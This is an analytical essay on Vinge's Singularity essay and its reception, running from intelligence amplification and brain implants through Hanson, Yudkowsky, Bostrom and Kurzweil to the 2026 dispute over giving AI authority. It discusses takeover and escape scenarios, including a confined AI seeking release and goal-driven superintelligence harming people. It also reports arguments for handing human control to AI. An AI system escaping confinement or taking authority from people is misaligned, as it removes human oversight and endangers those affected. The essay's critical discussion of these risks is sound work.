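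A human now adds very little to a chess engine, and often nothing that shows in the result. The draws do not quite prove that the human adds nothing, because if perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, two nearly perfect teams will draw even if one has the better human. Researchers have also rarely tested the question directly. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) mapped 84 groups of chess studies from 2023 to 2026 and found only seven that evaluated whether people and machines do better together than either does alone.

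### Joint work outside chess

Chess is a closed game with fixed rules, so a person might have more to add elsewhere. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, teams of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23.

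The team's performance depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, the team beat them by 0.46, but where the AI did better, the team fell short of it by 0.54. In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. When the same researchers tested the detection of fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule the AI.

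Most of that AI was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, teams beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than either the people or the AI, whichever was better, by 0.35. That shortfall looks larger than the earlier one, but the margins of error overlap. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, and they included only peer-reviewed papers, which are slow to cover new models.

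These results count against IA as a route to superhuman intelligence. If a person holds the machine back once it is the better of the two, this kind of IA stops working just when it would have to produce something superhuman.

Vinge might reply that few of these experiments tried what he had in mind. He complained in 1993 that decision-support systems were too much like oracles, and he wanted the user to guide the program as much as the program informed the user. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, an AI gave input and a person then made the final decision. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, though it cannot establish that the division was the cause. The 2024 analysis also found a small gain (0.19) when people and AI created something open-ended. This is encouraging for Vinge's proposal that people and computers make art together,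 but the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The experiments also start with a fixed goal. In his 2010 talk, Vinge paraphrased the writer David Brin's picture of a merged mind, in which the computer supplies processing power and the human supplies desires and aims. A person who adds nothing to the accuracy of an answer may still have decided that the question was worth asking, and measures of accuracy don't capture that contribution.

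### Links into the brain

Vinge also hoped for direct connections between brains and computers. He thought a link carrying 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims who could otherwise only pick from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but engineers would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and place a vast web of electrodes very precisely. He thought it would be far harder to build a link in addition to the brain's existing pathways, and he suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might grow around the electrodes.

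The latest speed reported for a person with a brain implant is about a tenth of Vinge's first target. Antipov's *Рекорд мозга* ("Brain record", 2026) reports that Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, announced that a participant had controlled a cursor by thought at 11.32 bits per second. That is slightly faster than the 8 to 10 bits per second that Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives for an able-bodied person using a mouse.

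*Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second* (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2025) reports that rate for an implant made by Paradromics, but in a preclinical benchmark, not in a patient's daily use. In its *Clinical Study*, Paradromics cautions against expecting the result to carry over directly to other applications. *High-Density EEG Enables the Fastest Visual Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) gives a theoretical peak of about 61 bits per second for a system that uses sensors outside the skull to work out which visual target a person is looking at. That figure excludes the time needed to look from one target to the next.

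Patients have benefited greatly from brain implants with much lower data rates than Vinge asked for. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man with motor neuron disease who used an implant independently every day for two years and works full time. Paradromics (2026) announced in September that its first participant had chosen her own words in real time and talked to her grandchildren on the phone.

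These devices restore abilities that most people already have. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) suggests that going further may be hard because, across many tasks, people turn their intentions into distinct outcomes at only about ten bits per second, a figure it takes from a survey by Zheng and Meister. For example, a very fast typist might produce ten characters a second, but English is so predictable that each one carries only about one bit. If the person is the bottleneck, a connection that can carry more data out of the brain will mostly transmit the same ten bits per second more reliably.

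This limit concerns output, whereas Vinge's million bits through the optic nerve would be input. The rates above all measure signals from the brain to a machine, so they don't show how much a machine could usefully send back. Even so, the Paradromics benchmark would have to improve 5,000-fold to match his figure.

### The Internet as a group mind

Of all his IA projects, Vinge thought the Internet was progressing fastest and might reach the Singularity first. He already saw a "group mind" in Usenet, an early system of discussion groups, and doubted that administrators could have kept computers of the day running without its help. By 2010 he was pointing out that the network would never have more than a few billion human users, while its machine side had much more room to grow. The Internet has not become superhumanly intelligent, and its largest contribution to AI has been indirect, since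 developers trained language models on text people had posted there.

### Sinister elites and bloody baggage

Vinge had hoped his discussion of intelligence amplification would produce clearly safer approaches to the Singularity. In the end, he was sure only that people should consider his proposals and that they might provide more options. Some seemed frightening on their face. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge did not think spreading the gains to everyone settled the matter either, since some people would see an Internet that woke up along with all mankind as a nightmare.

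His other worry was what IA would amplify. He wrote that millions of years of evolution have left people inclined to treat competition as deadly, even though losers today can often copy the winners' methods or join their enterprises. A creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one with a core "based on fang and talon". In his 2005 talk, Vinge credited his friend Mike Gannis with a good version of this argument, in which people carry "bloody baggage" that machines need not share. Gannis added that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first.

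Gannis's point about people is convincing, but his optimism about machines is much less so. A machine that doesn't enjoy fighting may still harm people if they are in the way of its goal. Vinge himself, in arguing against confinement, assumed a machine whose goal was to get out. Current AI systems are also not really built from scratch in Gannis's sense, because they learn from enormous quantities of human writing, including the baggage it carries.

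### Vinge's case for a soft takeoff

Vinge took the danger seriously but did not give up on IA. In 2005 he argued that it might help people achieve a soft takeoff, one spread over years. Thousands of researchers were already working on IA, many of them without considering the Singularity. If IA made them smarter, they could keep up as events approached the runaway. He conceded that this might not slow the transition, but said it would allow some thoughtful control. The Internet would let very large numbers of people monitor events and offer advice.

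To guard against the sinister elite, Vinge wanted society to strongly encourage public research and let as many people as possible benefit from it, since he thought governments could not ban secret military research. He considered humanity as a whole already wiser than any individual, so wide access was a matter of safety as well as fairness. In the 2008 interview that Orban published, he still found it unsettling that one part of society might undergo immense changes and move away from the rest, but he guessed that such people would be more benign than most past elites.

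In the same interview, Vinge credited Hans Moravec with a more hopeful idea. When Vinge presented the Singularity at a conference in 1982, Moravec agreed with everything except the name. Moravec intended to "ride that curve" and expected the change to make sense to anyone who took part in it. Vinge had claimed that people could not understand what came after the Singularity, but he came to accept that this might not matter if they grew smarter on the way.

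By 2010, Vinge's support for intelligence amplification (IA) depended on how quickly it arrived. He told enthusiasts, many of whom regarded IA as the safe and comforting path, that extreme IA would not be especially safe if it arrived abruptly, because "we humans are naturally bloody-minded". He thought gradual IA was still possible. This weakens the case for using IA to get a soft takeoff, because on his view IA is safe only if the takeoff is already soft.

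A researcher's use of an AI assistant to work faster counts as IA in Vinge's broad sense. METR tentatively credited such assistance with most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. The assistants may help researchers keep up with AI progress, but they also accelerate it.

### Halting AI to enhance people first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects superhuman machines built with present methods to kill everyone, is among those who now propose making people smarter first. Governments would halt the development of more powerful AI, scientists would find ways to increase human intelligence, and the smarter people would then work on building a safe superhuman machine. Vinge, by contrast, wanted IA to proceed alongside AI.

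Gannis was afraid of the aggression humans inherited from evolution. Yudkowsky is more afraid of a mind that lacks the rest of that inheritance, including the capacity to care about other people, which an enhanced human would at least start out with. I think Yudkowsky has the better argument, but it doesn't solve the problem of the elite, because the first few enhanced researchers would be making a decision on behalf of everyone else.

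The main difficulty is time. Doctors cannot yet select or edit embryos to produce much more intelligent people. Even if they could, a child born in 2027 would not turn 25 until 2052. At the pace METR measured, the length of task that AI models can complete grows roughly tenfold a year. If the halt broke down after ten years, the enhanced children would still be at primary school. Enhancing adults would be quicker, but brain implants so far only bring patients back towards ordinary abilities. The plan therefore needs a worldwide halt that lasts for decades, and Vinge did not believe governments could enforce any halt.

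### What would happen to the self

In the best case Vinge imagined in 1993, people would become their own successors, and their memory of where they came from would temper any injustice. Those who preferred to stay as they were would be treated kindly, perhaps with the appearance of being in charge. Even this did not reassure him, because a mind of fixed size would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. An immortal would therefore have to keep growing, and so would lose touch with its original self.

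Intelligence amplification (IA) threatens the self more directly. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech or writing allows. Parts of a self could then be copied and merged, and a self might expand or shrink to suit the problem. He argued that our ideas of good and evil assume "isolated, immutable minds" with only thin connections between them, so the new era would be too different to fit those ideas, however kindly people had brought it about.

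He is right about much of morality. If two people merge after one of them has made a promise, it is unclear who has to keep it. It is also unclear whom a court should punish if a murderer's memories are spread across five minds. But pain would still be bad in a mind that lasted an hour and then merged with another, so the ethics of suffering could stay largely the same.

Vinge thought ethics would survive in some form. He saw the beginnings of a replacement for today's ethics in a rule he attributed to I. J. Good: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He liked the rule, but admitted that its game-theoretic payoff was hard to state and that most of his friends did not believe it. He also suggested that rules might separate self from others by the bandwidth of the connection, so that two minds in close enough contact would count as one. By that test people today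 are very separate, at about ten bits a second. If that limit comes from how fast a person can form and act on distinctions, a better cable between two brains would not be enough to merge them.

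## How did Singularitarians and writers on AI risk read the essay?

In 1998 Robin Hanson asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, because conversations about it tended to wander before anyone had examined it critically. Thirteen sent comments and Vinge answered them, as Hanson recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. An open debate followed that September on the email list of the Extropians, a movement to overcome human limits through technology. Hanson had also invited I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and Eric Drexler, whose ideas Vinge had discussed in 1993, but none of them commented.

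### Would there be a runaway?

Hanson mainly criticized the idea of runaway self-improvement. He wrote that its believers tend to picture an engineer working to make itself 1% smarter, and assume this task stays equally hard as the engineer improves. But people usually make the easiest improvements first. Students learn the most valuable concepts early, and factory workers gain less and less from further practice. Engineers had used better computers for decades without speeding up Moore's Law, because their design problems grew harder as their tools improved.

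The pace of improvement depends heavily on how much harder each doubling of intelligence is than the last. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine's first doubling takes ten years and that each doubling makes it work twice as fast. If every doubling is equally hard, the second takes five years, the third takes two and a half, and the machine can complete any number of doublings within twenty years. If each is twice as hard as the last, every doubling takes ten years, which is ordinary exponential growth. If each is four times as hard, the first three take ten, twenty and forty years, and progress slows.

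Hanson also argued from economics that smarter or faster workers make some kinds of production cheaper, which raises the world's output once but does not make it grow faster from then on.

Vinge never answered this in detail. When others questioned his timing, he pointed to his reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which repeated the 1993 analogy that machines will outpace human thought much as human thought outpaced natural selection. Hanson took this to mean that faster processors produce faster progress, and gave two counterexamples. Progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much effect on growth. Hal Finney, another participant, suggested that computers might still be too small a part of the world's total thinking power to matter.

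Finney's explanation looks better now than it did then. The AI-assisted speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic is roughly what one would expect once computers do a large share of the thinking. But a single doubling of the pace could be a one-time gain, so Hanson may still be right about what comes next.

Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, had no doubt that human-level AI would arrive, but he doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow. After all, people already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists have not used it to make themselves smarter. (This is a poor comparison, because scientists cannot copy or rewrite their own brains, while developers can copy and retrain a program.)

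More's better argument was that a superintelligence, once it existed, would still have to wait for the results of experiments, raise money and work with slower people and institutions. He therefore expected a "Surge" instead of a Singularity, with progress faster than ever but no sudden break. Vinge replied that he still expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which would be "ever so much safer".

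Max More accepted that advances in pure reasoning might be less constrained, and later events fit his distinction fairly well. AI has advanced most in fields such as mathematics, which don't depend on laboratory experiments, while its effect on employment is still hard to measure.

### Would the world afterwards be unknowable?

Bostrom divided Vinge's idea into three claims: that progress would become extremely fast, that superintelligence would arrive, and that nobody could predict what came afterwards. He thought it unfortunate that some people had included the third claim in the definition of the Singularity. If nobody can know what the world will be like after the Singularity, nobody can tell how present actions will affect it, so there is no reason to try to make it go well. That conclusion was a serious problem for Vinge, who wanted people to choose the initial conditions.

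Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light. He expected it to keep the values its creators gave it, unless they made a serious mistake. He could imagine a superintelligence whose only goal was to turn the universe into park benches, but found it hard to see why anyone would build one.

Vinge still had the intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but said he enjoyed speculating about them anyway. He added that if the takeoff was soft, such speculation would be "a matter of life and death". The two positions are fairly easy to reconcile, because someone who wants to steer the Singularity mostly needs to predict the outcome rather than each step towards it. A beginner at chess, for example, can be very confident that a strong engine will win without being able to predict its moves.

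The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned whether superhuman machines would dominate people. He observed that the great physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that very intelligent machines might likewise not want to run human affairs. They might also occupy a niche that people do not use, much as humans and bacteria can both be called the dominant species on Earth.

Vinge liked the bacteria analogy. He suggested that superhumans might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could process data faster, although second- and third-rate ones might unfortunately still be stuck on Earth. But the analogy is optimistic about humans' prospects, because bacteria survive alongside people by being everywhere and breeding quickly. Large animals have done much worse, mostly because people wanted their land, not because anyone set out to rule them.

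By the end of the discussion, Vinge was defending only his two modest claims about superhuman intelligence and the progress that would follow it. He wrote that the form of the world afterwards was "not at all specified or restricted". Hanson gave up, complaining that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that superhumans would bring big changes, and that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast but was "not willing to elaborate on or defend them".

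That criticism was a little harsh about the date, since Vinge at least had the trend in hardware as evidence, but it was fair about the speed. Hanson pointed out that most people would accept the idea of enormous changes over a billion years, so the radical part of Vinge's view was that they might take only a few years. Anyone who wanted to argue that a runaway would leave no time to correct mistakes needed better support than Vinge had supplied.

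### Yudkowsky's case for hurrying

The most enthusiastic of the thirteen was Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager. He wrote in his comment that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not to humanity. He said that every intelligent species that did not destroy itself went through a Singularity, and that humans could not deliberately avoid it. He had T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005", which he called a target date, not a prediction. Such dates were partly a joke among fans. In *Excerpts from The Spike*, Damien Broderick describes Vinge telling an audience that some of them had formed a "2014 Club".

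Yudkowsky argued that the Singularity would be good because superintelligent minds would be better than people at working out what is truly good, and more likely to act on it. He thought that if they exterminated humanity, they would have reasons so compelling that a person who understood them would agree. He also thought that imposing goals on an AI was a terrible idea, because it might reinterpret them in unforeseen ways. But he noticed that his whole argument assumed moral questions have true answers which any sufficiently intelligent mind would find. If there are no such answers, he wrote, "I could be suicidally wrong".

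Vinge felt a strong emotional pull towards this and distrusted it for that reason. He observed that many of the most successful ideologies have claimed that something is both good and inevitable, whether or not either was true. He added that sometimes both are true, so people should compare their scenarios with events as they unfold.

In *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), Yudkowsky turned his enthusiasm into a programme. An earlier definition of "Singularitarian" had covered anyone who promoted the idea that technology would cause a singularity. He redefined the term to mean someone who thinks it is desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence through technology and who works towards it. A Singularitarian also had to be willing to share the fate of the rest of humanity, which excluded anyone who wanted to be the first superhuman and leave everyone else behind.

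Yudkowsky quotes the passage from one of Vinge's books where he first met the word "Singularity", and says that it captures the heart of the idea for him. He also repeats Vinge's argument that banning a technology would only hand it to others, whom Yudkowsky identifies as rogue states and terrorists. But he favoured stopping dangerous technologies from spreading once they existed, as with nuclear weapons.

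But he went further than Vinge by arguing that humanity's best chance was to create the Singularity "as fast as possible". He thought someone would eventually build either a superintelligence or a superweapon, and he expected nanotechnology to lead to a short, worldwide war. In his view, people could choose only which came first, and a superintelligence might at least have a conscience. He also argued that delay would leave many people to die of old age, at a time when 150,000 people were dying every day.

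The last point is weaker than it sounds. That death rate is about 55 million people a year, or 0.9% of the world's population in 2000. Even if a good Singularity ended death overnight, delaying it by a year would save more of the people then alive than would die during the delay, if the delay cut the risk of extinction by about one percentage point. The argument about superweapons is better, but it holds only if superintelligence is less dangerous than superweapons, which Yudkowsky later stopped believing.

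### His turn to the danger

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed an institution to bring about the Singularity. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on July 27, 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. An encyclopedia entry, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, gives the institute's original aim as accelerating AI development and dates its focus on AI's risks to 2005. The organisation later took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

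Yudkowsky's own views began to change earlier. In the 2001 revision of the *Principles*, he wrote that he had once been sure a superintelligence would be kind and loving, but that things had become more complicated. The institute was now studying "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals are designed to be benevolent. He still opposed giving up the technology. The contents list of his *Creating Friendly AI* has a minus sign beside relinquishment and a plus sign beside "selective support". By the time of *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), he no longer trusted a machine to find the right goal simply by being intelligent. He tried to specify the goal himself, as roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

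In the blog post *Three Major Singularity Schools* (MIRI, 2007), Yudkowsky distinguished his position from Vinge's. The "Accelerating Change" school, represented by Ray Kurzweil, extrapolates smooth trends to predict when technologies will arrive. Vinge represents the "Event Horizon" school, whose strong claim is that nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do. Yudkowsky placed himself with Good in the "Intelligence Explosion" school. He argued that the three schools' basic claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. For example, nobody can extend Moore's Law to 2099 if superhuman minds will have taken over chip design long before then.

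This classification is useful but unfair to Vinge. He had modeled the runaway on Good's intelligence explosion, and by 1998 he had softened his claim about unpredictability.

The essay also describes the explosion more precisely than Vinge had, by comparing it to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement in intelligence leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, the improvements keep multiplying. If each leads to 0.9 more, one initial improvement produces only about ten in total before the process dies out. In these terms, Hanson's objection was that the average would fall below one as the easy improvements ran out. Yudkowsky defended a fast takeoff against Hanson at length in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

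In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers train modern AI systems instead of designing them, and so cannot choose the systems' goals. They also argue that a superintelligence with almost any goals other than the intended ones would use the resources people need to live. They call for an international halt to its development.

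Yudkowsky kept Vinge's belief that superhuman intelligence would be the decisive event in history and might come too fast for people to correct their mistakes. He dropped the claim that nobody could prevent it. He also gave up the idea that the world after the Singularity is strictly unpredictable, since he forecast that everyone would die. His earlier belief that greater intelligence would bring greater goodness did not come from Vinge, who in 1993 named human extinction as a possible outcome.

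Vinge's warning about ideologies applies to the new position too. The belief that a catastrophe is coming but can still be stopped has also drawn people to many causes, some of them mistaken. The remedy, as Vinge suggested in 1998, is to check the claims against events.

### Kurzweil's smooth curve and Bostrom's order of arrival

Kurzweil has done more than anyone else to spread a hopeful version of the Singularity. He predicts that AI will match every human ability by 2029 and people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with it, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay on a University of Southern California website. He bases these predictions on a "law of accelerating returns", under which technological progress is exponential. He set out the case in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

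In a 2005 talk, Vinge listed Kurzweil's book among examples of a soft takeoff. Kurzweil's forecast is of a different kind from Vinge's, because an exponential curve has no point at which it breaks down. Kurzweil's date is when he thinks the accumulated change will have become overwhelming, while Vinge's Singularity begins with a particular event, the creation of a superhuman mind. Kurzweil also asked much less of a Singularitarian than Yudkowsky did. In his 2005 book, a Singularitarian is anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life.

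The two camps were not rivals in practice. *The Singularity Wars*, an insider's history, describes Kurzweil as the driving force behind Singularity University, founded in 2008, and says he also served on the board of Yudkowsky's institute.

The economist John Quiggin reviewed Kurzweil's book in 2005 and named Vinge as an earlier populariser of the idea. He reposted the review twice in the autumn of 2026. In a new introduction, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), he argues that the economic effect of cheaper computing depends on the elasticity of demand, or how strongly buyers respond to a lower price. If the price falls to a tenth of its original level and the elasticity is exactly 1, people buy ten times as much and total spending stays the same. Spending doubles if the elasticity is 1.3 and halves if it is 0.7.

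Quiggin says the elasticity for computing has been close to 1 for decades. He says superintelligent agents would raise it and AI would take over the economy, but he thinks it slightly more likely that AI will transform fields such as coding and mathematics and change others little. More expected something similar in 1998. Quiggin's argument is a good objection to inferring a transformed world directly from a falling price, as Kurzweil tends to do. It matters less to Vinge's argument, because a machine could be dangerous without accounting for much of the economy.

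Bostrom, too, came to this subject through the enthusiasts. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* traces his ideas to the transhumanist movement, which he had joined about two decades earlier, and quotes him comparing humanity to "small children playing with a bomb". In *Superintelligence* (2014), he says Vinge's "seminal essay" began to popularise the singularity. By then he took the park benches much more seriously. A machine that fills the universe with paperclips is one of the book's central examples of what could go wrong, because a developer might build one by accident.

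Bostrom also accepted much of Vinge's fatalism but still tried to steer. He conjectured that, as long as research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide, but that they may be able to influence the order in which they obtain them. He recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. For example, he thought it better to develop superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, because a safe superintelligence could help control nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe.

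This improves on Vinge's avalanche, because delaying an inevitable event can be very useful if something protective arrives in the meantime. But somebody has to judge correctly which technologies are protective and which are dangerous. Some AI researchers also criticized Bostrom's policy. Goertzel (2015), who ran an AI company, read him as wanting heavy regulation and perhaps a small group of government-approved researchers, arrangements of a kind Vinge had distrusted.

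### A gentle Singularity, and who should decide

OpenAI's Sam Altman used the same vocabulary in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and the takeoff had begun, but that daily life had changed surprisingly little. He expected the Singularity to happen bit by bit, with people adapting as they went. He wanted developers to solve the alignment problem first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

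In Vinge's terms, this is a soft takeoff. But Altman also made forecasts for particular years, so he seems to use "event horizon" to mean a point of no return rather than a limit on what people can foresee. His use of these terms is poor evidence that Vinge influenced him, because they were widely used by 2025. His hopeful tone is closer to Kurzweil's than to Vinge's.

By November 2026 the argument had moved on to how much authority people should give superintelligent AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should. They reasoned that once an AI is demonstrably better at preventing disasters or curing disease, keeping people in control is irrational and perhaps unethical. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta,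 wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman also defended human agency.

Mills cited several remarks by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said people would really want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. He also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

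Amodei replied that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and called the suggestion "absurd". Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused unnamed rivals of adopting slogans about human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

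Most of those remarks fit his distinction, since a self-driving car is safety-critical but doesn't govern anyone. The possible economy is harder to fit, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. Amodei did, however, offer it as one possibility and say the AI's judgements could derive from human values.

The distinction may also fail without anyone choosing to abandon it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. If so, a parliament could keep all its formal powers over AI but have no way to judge the advice it was voting on. This resembles Vinge's problem with confinement, in which people control whether an AI is released but cannot fully follow its reasoning.
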